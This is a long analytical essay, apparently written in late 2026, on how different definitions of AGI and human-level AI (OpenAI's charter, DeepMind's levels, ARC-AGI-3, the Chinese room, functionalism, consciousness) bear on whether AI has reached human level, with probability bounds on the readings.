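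AI hadn't met this definition by late 2026. In January, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had met it. Cotra disagreed in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, because the model still couldn't do some useful things people do, such as run a vending machine at a profit. Cotra attributed such failures partly to weak long-term memory and an inability to learn on the job. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, considered the definition "clearly not reached" early in 2026. He took it to require that employers prefer an AI to a person for almost any job, which is stricter than the charter's "most".

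OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra was stronger but still uneven. It scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, according to OpenAI figures collected by the AGI Society. These scores don't show whether Astra outperforms people, which depends on how well people do on the same tasks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than its predecessor on a benchmark that weights tasks by their economic value, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. METR found in November that models did much worse on tasks calling for judgement. This also counts against the definition having been met, because so much paid work depends on judgement.

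### Every cognitive ability

Google DeepMind, which Hassabis runs, bases its standard on the human mind. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, describe the milestone as a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities that humans have". Geoffrey Hinton's definition is slightly easier to meet, since it requires AI to be at least as good as humans at *nearly* all cognitive tasks.

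To make this measurable, Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose giving the same tests to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. For each faculty, researchers would then calculate the percentage of people the system outperformed.

A system that scored above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample on each one. Few people could do this. If the ten scores were independent, only one person in 1,024 would score above the median on all of them. But people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the proportion is higher, though still far below half. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample at anything cognitive. Both systems could reasonably be described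 as having human abilities, but getting from the first to the second might take years of work.

Nobody could score AI against this standard when Burnell and colleagues published it in March 2026. They found large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). Many of the good tests were public, so the answers might have been in models' training data. The group was working with academics on new, private tests.

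In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues had already published a standard with a score. It requires an AGI to have at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The ten abilities it scores come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of data on human mental tests and which underlies most modern IQ tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI.

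| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's scores show the unevenness that researchers call jagged abilities. It got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, which nearly every adult does all day. Human abilities vary too, but a person this good at mathematics who couldn't remember yesterday would be considered to have a medical condition.

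Adding up the scores can hide such a gap. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90, which looks very close to human level, but it would start each day at work with no memory of the days before. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that an extreme weakness in one ability usually impairs a person as a whole, and that a score for AI should reflect this. One way to do that is to use the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. A single zero makes the result zero, so GPT-5 would fall from 57 to 0. Neither number is obviously right, but the total matters less than it seems, because the definition requires a system to match people on every ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) therefore concludes that a system with uneven abilities fails the test whatever its average.

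People with severe amnesia are a hard case for this definition. Most people would still consider a professor intelligent if she lost the ability to form new memories, but she would fail to match a well-educated adult. A defender could answer that the definition describes what an AI needs to stand in for a typical educated person, which the professor could no longer do either.

Memory also raises the question of whether to test a model alone or with its tools. A model that can't store memories can write notes to a file and read them the next day. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because people will use it that way. They admit that this is a little like saying a calculator makes a person more intelligent.

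The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues was therefore not met in 2025. In August 2026, their website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer systems would probably score higher. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better with good software around it, especially on memory, but highly doubted it would get full marks on every ability.

### Google DeepMind's levels

Some researchers think a single threshold is a mistake. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied nine earlier definitions and replaced the threshold with a scale in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). The scale separates generality, meaning how many kinds of task a system can do, from performance, meaning how well it does them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists the levels of performance:

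- Emerging: equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better.
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than every human.

A narrow system can reach a high level on its own task. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is rated Virtuoso at Go but can't do anything else. To count as general, a system has to perform at its level on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills.

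The word "skilled" makes the standard much harder to meet. Most adults don't speak Portuguese, so a system can translate it better than half of all adults without outperforming anyone who speaks it. To be Competent at translation, the system has to do better than half of the people who can translate.

Language models had already reached the lowest general level, Emerging AGI, when the scale came out. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) reports that AI systems of about 2024 were still at that level, and Todd writes that a 2025 update to the scale kept them there. On this scale, a kind of AGI has existed since 2023, though it only has to match an unskilled person.

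It is harder to decide whether the systems of late 2026 were Competent. They were far better than the median mathematician at solving open problems, and METR found that they usually matched or beat skilled people on its programming tasks. But the scale has no official list of tasks. A system that performed at the 95th percentile on four fifths of office tasks and worse than a beginner on the rest might qualify, because Morris and colleagues require Competent performance only on most tasks. Someone could still argue that the remaining fifth included learning new skills and was essential. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the scale for treating systems as either narrow or general. They propose five levels of generality, with level four for mastering most human cognitive tasks and level five for mastering all of them.

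### Learning new skills as efficiently as people

A system can be good at a task because it has practised it millions of times. François Chollet, an AI researcher, has long argued that such skill is weak evidence of intelligence, which he thinks is the ability to learn something new from little experience. The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests around this idea, counts a system as AGI if it can learn any skill that people can learn, and do so just as efficiently.

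ARC Prize's test ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out what the controls do and what the goal is, and plan how to reach it. About 500 members of the public tried the games, and people could solve all of them. ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level.

AI scored below 1 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games not long before it mastered them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard setup and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that supports features OpenAI provides.

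The two scores come from the same model with different software around it, which engineers call a harness. A long game takes many separate requests to the model. Under the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote and lost the rest of its reasoning after each request. OpenAI's adapter kept that hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed the history when a game grew long. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even when the testers set its reasoning effort to "none". The best run with the adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

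Both figures are valid, but they suit different comparisons. The standard harness gives every company's model the same conditions, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent should be compared with 62.7 per cent. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared it with the 99.9 per cent instead. But a person playing the games remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapter arguably makes Astra's conditions closer to a human player's. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. It now publishes both scores.

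Astra also learned efficiently, at least by ARC Prize's measure. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

Other measures of efficiency give a very different result. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, and estimates that the energy their brains used would have cost less than a tenth of a cent. Astra had also been trained on an enormous amount of text before its first game. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who started the AGI field, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system should be much more compact than a person, have read far less, and still learn and reason better. A defender of Astra could reply that people also bring years of experience to the games, and half a billion years of evolution before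 that. ARC Prize's definition doesn't specify which of these inputs to count.

ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. When it launched the test, it said a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was AGI, because the games are small, have fixed rules and clear endings, and lack the open-endedness of the real world. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". That seems right, since the definition covers *any* skill a human can acquire. Somebody who learns a hundred unfamiliar puzzles quickly may still be slow to learn nursing. No existing test covers enough skills to show whether a system meets the whole definition.

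### How three choices move the bar

These definitions differ mainly in which people they use for comparison, how many tasks they cover, and whether physical work counts.

| Definition | Compared with | How much it covers | Physical work | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | an ordinary person | typed conversation | no | met |
| OpenAI's charter | people who do the work | most valuable work | not excluded | not met |
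| Hendrycks and colleagues | a well-educated adult | all ten abilities | no | not met when last scored, in 2025 |
| Burnell and colleagues | adults who finished secondary school | all ten faculties | movement only | can't be scored yet |
| DeepMind's Emerging level | an unskilled person | a wide range of tasks | no | met |
| DeepMind's Competent level | the median skilled adult | a wide range of tasks | no | not met when last rated, in 2025 |
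| ARC Prize | people learning the same skill | any skill | not excluded | can't be scored as a whole |

How hard a definition is to meet depends on which people AI is compared with. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) calls AI that performs tasks at the level of an average person "weak" AGI, AI that performs most tasks at expert level "partial" AGI, and AI that can do roughly all intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level, without help, "full" AGI. Most people have never written a computer program or diagnosed a patient, so AI can beat the average person at such work long before it is good enough to employ. AI Impacts uses a still higher standard, comparing AI with the most proficient human at virtually every task.

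Changing "most" tasks to "all" may make a definition even harder to meet. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks and a system has a 99 per cent chance of matching people at each one, independently of the others. It will almost certainly match them at more than 950 tasks, but the chance that it matches them at all 1,000 is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Real tasks aren't independent, because one weakness, such as poor memory, can spoil many of them at once. Fixing that weakness can remove many failures together, but until then the system doesn't meet a definition that requires all tasks.

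Because AI's abilities are uneven, it could meet the "most" standard many years before the "all" standard. Todd's list of things that AI did worse than almost all humans early in 2026 included organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, knowing how confident to be, and dealing with people who were trying to cheat it. The same systems knew more languages than any human. By the time a system matched humans at its weakest tasks, and so met the "all" standard, it would be far above human level at nearly everything else. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) concludes that there is "no clear finish line" for AGI and recommends watching particular dangerous abilities instead, such as expert virology.

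Most of the cognitive definitions leave out physical work. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues think the ability to do it would make a system more general but isn't required. Older ideas of human-level AI often included it. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes the "coffee test", often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, which requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. A teenager could pass this test, but a system without a robot body couldn't attempt it, even if it had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

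Cotra proposes a milestone in which a population of AI systems could keep running and copying itself if every human suddenly died. This would depend heavily on physical work, because the systems would have to mine quartz, make chips and repair power stations. They would also have to invent replacements for whatever ran out. Cotra considered this more likely than not within ten years of January 2026. The milestone is much harder to reach than matching an office worker, but people could agree far more easily on whether AI had reached it.

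### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once did in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age.

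Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". NVIDIA is a major partner of OpenAI and sells the chips that such models run on. Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

The AGI Society confirmed on 10 September that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition or test. It then checked Astra against the tests that researchers had proposed, from the Turing test to the coffee test. It found no generally accepted test of AGI, and many of the proposed tests had never been tried on Astra. The only evidence on the Turing test, for example, came from earlier GPT models.

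The AGI Society also warned against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. Within days of the release, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it. The distinction matters for Huang's claim, which was about Astra, but it matters less for whether AI as a whole has reached human level. If the standard is what all of humanity can do, as it is for AI Impacts, it seems fair to count what all AI systems can do together.

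Outside experts mostly rejected the claims, for different reasons. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would be "amazed" if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, and expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He noted that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence. Johnson thought that nobody could establish the claim without a stable definition. Goertzel told Musser that when he used Astra, it did only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it still lacked a creative spark. His complaint sets a high bar, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would be human-level by most definitions, but he presumably meant only the work he had given it.

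Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years earlier. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were already general, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. His view is compatible with Walsh's, since he is talking about generality and Walsh about matching people at everything.

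Forrester, a research and consulting firm, accepts that AGI is here but considers it barely competent. It accuses critics such as Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus co-wrote the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but he answered Huang with ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage had proposed for a bet. A system would have to complete at least eight of them, and Forrester thinks that several look more like superintelligence. That criticism may be fair, but Marcus didn't need the ten tasks to reject Huang's claim. Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, somebody would have to show that Astra matches a well-educated adult on all ten abilities, including storing new memories, and Huang hadn't tried to.

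## Definitions that ask for more than performance

A system could match people on every performance test and still fail some definitions of human-level AI, because these also specify what must happen inside the system or what kind of thing it must be. The most commonly proposed extra conditions are understanding, a certain inner process, its own goals, a body and consciousness. Better test scores wouldn't necessarily bring AI closer to meeting any of them, so someone who holds such a definition needs separate reasons to believe that AI will eventually reach human level.

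### The Chinese room

*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) makes the best-known argument for requiring understanding. Researchers at Yale had written a program that answered questions about short stories. Given a story about a man who stormed out of a restaurant because his hamburger was burnt, the program could infer that he hadn't eaten it, which the story didn't mention. Some people claimed that such a program literally understood the stories.

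Searle, who reads no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room with piles of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes, follows the rules, and passes back other symbols. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He does everything a computer would do if the rulebook were its program, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that running a program, whatever the program is, is never enough by itself to produce understanding.

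The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know which symbol meant "hamburger".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a stronger version of this reply. If someone outside the room asked in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers wouldn't describe Searle. So if anyone understands Chinese, it is a separate mind that the running program creates, with its own beliefs and memories. Searle's ignorance of Chinese would then be as irrelevant as any single neuron's ignorance of English. Neither this reply nor Searle's story proves whether the second mind exists. Searle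 objects that the only reason to believe in it is that the answers are good, and the two sides disagree about whether good answers are enough.

Other critics agree that the program in the room understands nothing, and propose a better machine. A robot with cameras and arms might learn what a hamburger is by seeing one. Searle replies that a person inside the robot would just receive more symbols, without knowing that some of them came from a camera. To critics who would simulate every neuron of a Chinese speaker, he gives a similar answer. He imagines a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with one pipe for each connection in the brain, and argues that nothing there understands Chinese. If he is right, a brain emulation could talk just like the person it copied without understanding anything.

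Searle argues that programming an ordinary computer can't be enough to make it understand, but he doesn't rule out machines that think. He thinks that brains are machines, and that an artificial machine with the same "causal powers" as a brain would think, perhaps even if it were made of different chemicals. Some critics replied that engineers would eventually build devices with whatever causal processes understanding needs. He had no real objection, except that this redefines "AI" as anything artificial that thinks. His argument therefore leaves open whether AI will eventually reach human level, even if that requires understanding. Since he doesn't specify which causal powers matter, nobody can estimate how hard it would be to build a machine that has them.

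### Measuring intelligence by behaviour alone

Chalmers avoids this dispute by defining intelligence as behaviour. Searle could accept Chalmers's conclusion on those terms, because he never denied that a program might give perfect answers. The conclusion is still important, because machines that produced the work of great scientists would transform the world whether or not they understood it.

But an argument about outputs can't show that a machine has a mind, or that mistreating it would be wrong. Chalmers does believe that a system with both a person's outputs and the computational structure of a person's brain would also have the inner side of a mind. He defends that as a further claim, and it doesn't obviously apply to a language model, whose structure is very different from a brain's.

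### The exchange in *Nature*

In February 2026 the journal *Nature* published a comment by four academics at the University of California San Diego, who work in philosophy, linguistics and machine learning. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answer yes. They start from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, reports that they sort the evidence into three tiers:

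- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level: gold medals in academic olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues hold that the leading language models had already reached the first two tiers. They don't require the third, because very few people reach it.

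Chen and colleagues also think it is unfair to demand more of a machine than people demand of one another. People use conversation and problem-solving to judge whether others understand, without looking inside their heads. According to the extracts in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they do so "on the basis of much weaker evidence" than language models now provide.

They reject several conditions as inessential. General intelligence doesn't require perfection, since people misremember things and confidently make false claims, so a model's false statements don't disqualify it. It doesn't require mastery of every subject, which no person has, or abilities beyond the human level. A system needn't work like a human brain. It also needn't learn as quickly as a person does, because a chess master who took ten years to become one plays as well as one who took a single year.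 Finally, it needs neither a body nor goals of its own, although these two conditions are harder to dismiss because ordinary people have both.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, objects that behaviour can't define intelligence. He imagines a table that lists a good reply to everything anyone could type. A machine that looked up its replies in the table would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table couldn't be built, because an alphabet of 30 characters allows about 10^148 messages of 100 characters, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin considers the size irrelevant, because the example is meant only to show that good behaviour and intelligence are different things.

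This is correct as a point about definitions. But Chen and colleagues also use behaviour as evidence, and there the table's size matters. Nobody could build the table, so a machine that answers new questions well must be doing something other than looking up replies. Maudlin responds that how an answer was produced is also evidence. A shopper can normally recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that somebody has been making convincing fakes. He thinks people should be similarly careful with machines that engineers built to produce human-sounding text.

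*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces Chen and colleagues' claim to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its causal role rather than the material that plays it. Functionalism is more demanding than a test of behaviour. A functionalist can deny that the giant table thinks, because nothing inside it plays the role of a belief or an intention.

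*Nature* later published a short reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, their main complaints are that Chen and colleagues are lowering the standard for AGI and that similar outputs can come from very different processes. In his own summary, which appears in New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), Capraro writes that "the same behavioral output can come from totally different epistemic pipelines".

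On the first complaint, they argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that people have since weakened it to mean high benchmark scores or the ability to do a large share of paid work. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. But Gubrud's 1997 definition already referred to replacing human intelligence in practical work. Legg and Hutter's definition is also about performance, though across a much wider range of situations than any benchmark covers. So a machine could meet the original standard without having any particular inner process.

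### Unreliable machines and the wrong kind of process

Much of Quattrociocchi and colleagues' evidence concerns reliability. They report that models give different results when a prompt is reworded, struggle with long tasks, and depend on people to set up and correct their work. In one medical study, models stayed accurate when key information was missing, which suggests that they weren't using that information. They also became unstable after small changes to the questions.

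These are failures of performance, so researchers can measure them and engineers can try to fix them. Some of the evidence is already out of date. Early in 2026 the critics could describe AI's mathematical successes as isolated results on sometimes obscure problems, but that description no longer fits after November's AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The other failures they cite may take longer to fix, but nothing about them suggests they are permanent.

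The complaint about process is different, because a machine might behave perfectly and still work in the wrong way. Quattrociocchi and colleagues support it with a 1964 experiment in which researchers trained pigeons to recognize whether a photograph had people in it. The birds could then sort photographs they had never seen, but this didn't show that they could reason abstractly.

Their more direct evidence is a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict using different criteria. When evidence was thin or conflicting, people often withheld judgement or became less confident, while models tended to give a confident answer anyway. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call this "epistemia", meaning that the models produce plausible-sounding text instead of an actual evaluation.

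The study doesn't isolate process as well as they suggest, because misplaced confidence is visible in the answers. A test that scored both confidence and the verdict would detect it, and training might reduce it. The complaint about process would be separate from complaints about performance only if models became as careful as people in every test and critics still denied that the models were judging anything. No improvement in behaviour could answer those critics, so on their view language models might never count as human-level, although a machine that worked more like a brain still could.

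In *AI and the human mind*, a separate reply also published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues wrongly treat people and language models as similar black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, and intelligence is the only explanation available. But engineers built language models and know that the models work by predicting tokens, which are small pieces of text. Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain what the models do, without supposing that they understand anything. On this view, AGI is possible in principle, but showing that a system has achieved it would require evidence that the system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

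Perhaps no machine could ever meet that condition, because every machine has some mechanism, and discovering it would count against the machine's intelligence. By the same rule, people would lose their claim to intelligence if neuroscientists ever explained the brain completely. Vannacci could exempt people on the ground that the concept of intelligence comes from them, but then the condition would no longer be the same for people and machines.

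"Predicting tokens" also probably doesn't explain very much. It describes what a model produces, but not how the model works out which token should come next in a proof. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, tells Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that interpretability research, which examines the internal workings of models, can now provide evidence of what information they encode and how they use it. Researchers can therefore test a condition about mechanism if its supporters specify the mechanism.

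LeCun roughly specifies a condition beyond performance. In The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, he describes intelligence as representing reality in a way that allows predictions, and he expects machines to meet this condition eventually. Chen and colleagues set an easier standard for having such a "world model", one that a system can meet through performance alone. In their view, it only has to predict what would happen if circumstances were different, for example that a glass would break if it fell on stone instead of carpet.

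Some conditions that sound like requirements for how a system works are predictions about what it can do. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) lists 23 structural constraints that more data and computing power alone can't satisfy. One is symbol grounding, the connection between words and the things they refer to. But Bakshi defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain. A system that could do that without grounded symbols would be generally intelligent by this definition, and Bakshi would have been wrong to include grounding in the list.

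### A body and goals of its own

Chen and colleagues argue that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to them by radio. They add that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that his physical limitations didn't reduce his intelligence. Will Conner replies on Daily Nous that Hawking did have a body and made his own decisions. Conner takes the case for embodiment to be that general intelligence requires getting feedback from an environment and adapting to it.

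Daniel Story, another commenter, finds a tension in Chen and colleagues' definition. They define general intelligence by the cognitive tasks that humans can do, but call it biased to include tasks that involve controlling a body. An alien that communicates by radio might be intelligent, but if controlling movement is a core human ability, the alien would lack general intelligence by their definition.

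Experience of the world may also affect tasks that look purely verbal. In the discussion under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), the legal philosopher Brian Leiter says that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He attributes this to the models' training on written judgments, which leave out many of the real reasons for a decision. For this task, a machine might benefit more from time in courtrooms than from the ability to move around.

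Whatever the reason for requiring a body, a machine can have one, as robots already do. Requiring a body could delay human-level AI, perhaps by a long time if the body has to be as dexterous as a person's, but it gives no reason to think that human-level AI will never arrive.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also count the lack of persistent goals against current systems. Conner finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system has to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. Chen and colleagues concede that current models don't form independent goals, but compare them to an imagined Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately and speaks only when asked. This oracle would be intelligent in one sense, but it couldn't replace a manager who has to notice that something needs doing.

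"Goals of its own" can mean several things. If it means acting without a fresh request each time, engineers can give a system a standing objective and leave it running. If it means having goals that came from nowhere else, people don't qualify either, since their goals come from evolution, upbringing and other people. A commenter on Leiter Reports suggests an intermediate condition, that the system must represent itself as doing one thing in order to achieve another. The commenter sees no barrier in principle to a machine doing this, and no need to settle first whether it is conscious.

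The greater obstacle may be that developers don't want to build a machine that chooses its own long-term goals. Such a machine would be harder to control, and OpenAI and the British government both say that people must stay in control. If human-level AI must have independent goals, people have an extra reason not to build it.

### Consciousness

A conscious system has subjective experience, meaning there is something it is like to be that system. In his later work Searle closely connected understanding with consciousness, but a system could have one without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone might hold that a program could understand language without being conscious, or that a robot could be as conscious as a dog without understanding any language.

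For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about "digital minds", meaning computer systems with a capacity for subjective experience. Participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The remaining four claimed no specific expertise.

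Sixty-six participants estimated the probability that digital minds are possible in principle. The median was 90 per cent, the mean was 86.4 per cent, and the most common answer was 100 per cent. Many participants thought that experience depends on how a brain is organised, which a computer could copy. Some argued that if a brain's parts were gradually replaced with artificial ones that do the same job, it would be strange for experience to disappear while thinking continued as before. Sceptics replied that experience might require living tissue, or that it might not come from computation.

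The long-run claim depends more on whether anyone will create digital minds than on whether they are possible. The median estimate of the chance that someone will create them was 73 per cent and the mean was 70.7 per cent, both lower than for possibility, although only eight people gave less than 50 per cent. Dividing this mean by the mean for possibility gives about 82 per cent, roughly the chance the group gave to someone creating digital minds if they are possible. The median estimate was 50 per cent that someone will do so by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100.

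These figures don't measure what experts in general believe. Caviola and Saad recruited participants largely through research groups and professional networks interested in the subject, and warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. The question about creation also covered only minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare, meaning how well or badly life can go for them, rather than any conscious computer. Caviola and Saad cite a larger and more representative survey in which AI researchers and the American public both gave 2050 as the median date by which conscious AI would be as likely as not.

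Caviola and Saad defined AGI as a system that equals or outperforms humans at almost all economically valuable tasks. Most participants (89 per cent) also thought that digital minds, meaning conscious AI, were unlikely to arrive before AGI. People could therefore agree about what AI can do but disagree for a long time about whether it is human-level.

That disagreement might never end, because no accepted test can detect consciousness in a machine. Asking the machine isn't enough, because its training text is full of people describing their experiences, and developers can train it to claim or deny consciousness. If human-level AI has to be conscious, it could arrive without anyone being able to confirm it.

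### Which conditions are reasonable

What a definition can reasonably require depends partly on its purpose. An employer choosing between a machine and an accountant needs to know how well each does the accounts, and can ignore whether the machine is conscious. Consciousness does matter to someone deciding whether it would be cruel to switch the machine off. "Human-level" suggests a comparison of ability, so performance seems the more natural standard for most uses of the phrase, but it can still be reasonable to require that a machine understand or feel.

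Supporters of the long-run claim can't fairly call a condition unreasonable just because machines might never meet it. Two fairer tests are whether the condition's proponents can say what would satisfy it and whether they apply it to people as well. Having a body and pursuing goals over time both pass easily. Consciousness passes the second test, since people have it, but its proponents have more trouble saying what would satisfy it. Vannacci's condition does badly on the second test. A rule that only living things can be intelligent would make human-level AI impossible without identifying anything that a machine couldn't do. Even Maudlin treats a system's origin as evidence about its intelligence, and would more readily attribute intelligence to an evolved alien made of silicon.

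The every-definition reading can't be more probable than the least probable condition that a reasonable definition may include. Suppose somebody is 95 per cent sure that AI will eventually match people's performance, but gives conscious AI only a 73 per cent chance of ever existing. That person can give the every-definition reading at most 73 per cent if a reasonable definition may require consciousness, and perhaps close to zero if one may require a process that nobody can explain. If only performance counts, the figure could be as high as 95 per cent, though the person expects machines to do the same things in all three cases.

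## Whether vagueness makes arrival more or less certain

The claim that AI will eventually reach human level on any reasonable definition is ambiguous, because "any" can mean "at least one" or "every". Someone who asks whether any guests have come wants to know about at least one, but a shop that is cheaper than any other is cheaper than all of them. The claim could therefore mean that AI will meet at least one reasonable definition of human level, or that it will meet them all.

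The vaguer "human level" is, the more definitions of it people can accept as reasonable. Each extra definition gives AI another way to make the some-definition reading true, but also another condition to meet before the every-definition reading is true. Adding one can therefore never lower the probability of the first reading or raise that of the second.

AI passed the Turing test in 2025, so anyone who considers that test a reasonable definition of human level should think AI has already reached human level on at least one reasonable definition. Whether it will do so on every reasonable definition is still open, and the probability depends heavily on which definitions are included.

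### Bounds on the two readings

Suppose somebody accepts three definitions of human-level AI. The first requires AI to do most paid work better than people, the second to learn any skill as efficiently as a person, and the third to be conscious. For each definition, this person estimates the chance that AI will ever meet it and the chance that AI will meet it by 2030. The estimates in the first three rows of this table are invented, and the other rows follow from them.

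| | Ever | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Does most paid work | 99% | 90% |
| Learns as efficiently as a person | 97% | 40% |
| Is conscious | 60% | 10% |
| At least one of the three | 99–100% | 90–100% |
| All three | 56–60% | 0–10% |
| Both paid work and learning | 96–97% | 30–40% |

AI that meets the definition about paid work meets at least one definition, so the some-definition reading has a probability of at least 99 per cent in the long run. AI can't meet all three definitions without being conscious, so the every-definition reading has a probability of at most 60 per cent. That probability is also at least 56 per cent, because the chances of failing the three definitions are 1, 3 and 40 per cent, and the chance of failing at least one can't be more than their sum, 44 per cent.

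The chance that AI meets all three definitions depends on how far the failures overlap. It is 60 per cent if AI fails the other two definitions only in futures where it also never becomes conscious, for example because people have died out, and 56 per cent if the three failures always happen in different futures.

If this person decides that a reasonable definition can't require consciousness, their probability for the every-definition reading rises to between 96 and 97 per cent. That is at most four percentage points below their probability for the some-definition reading, so it hardly matters which reading people have in mind.

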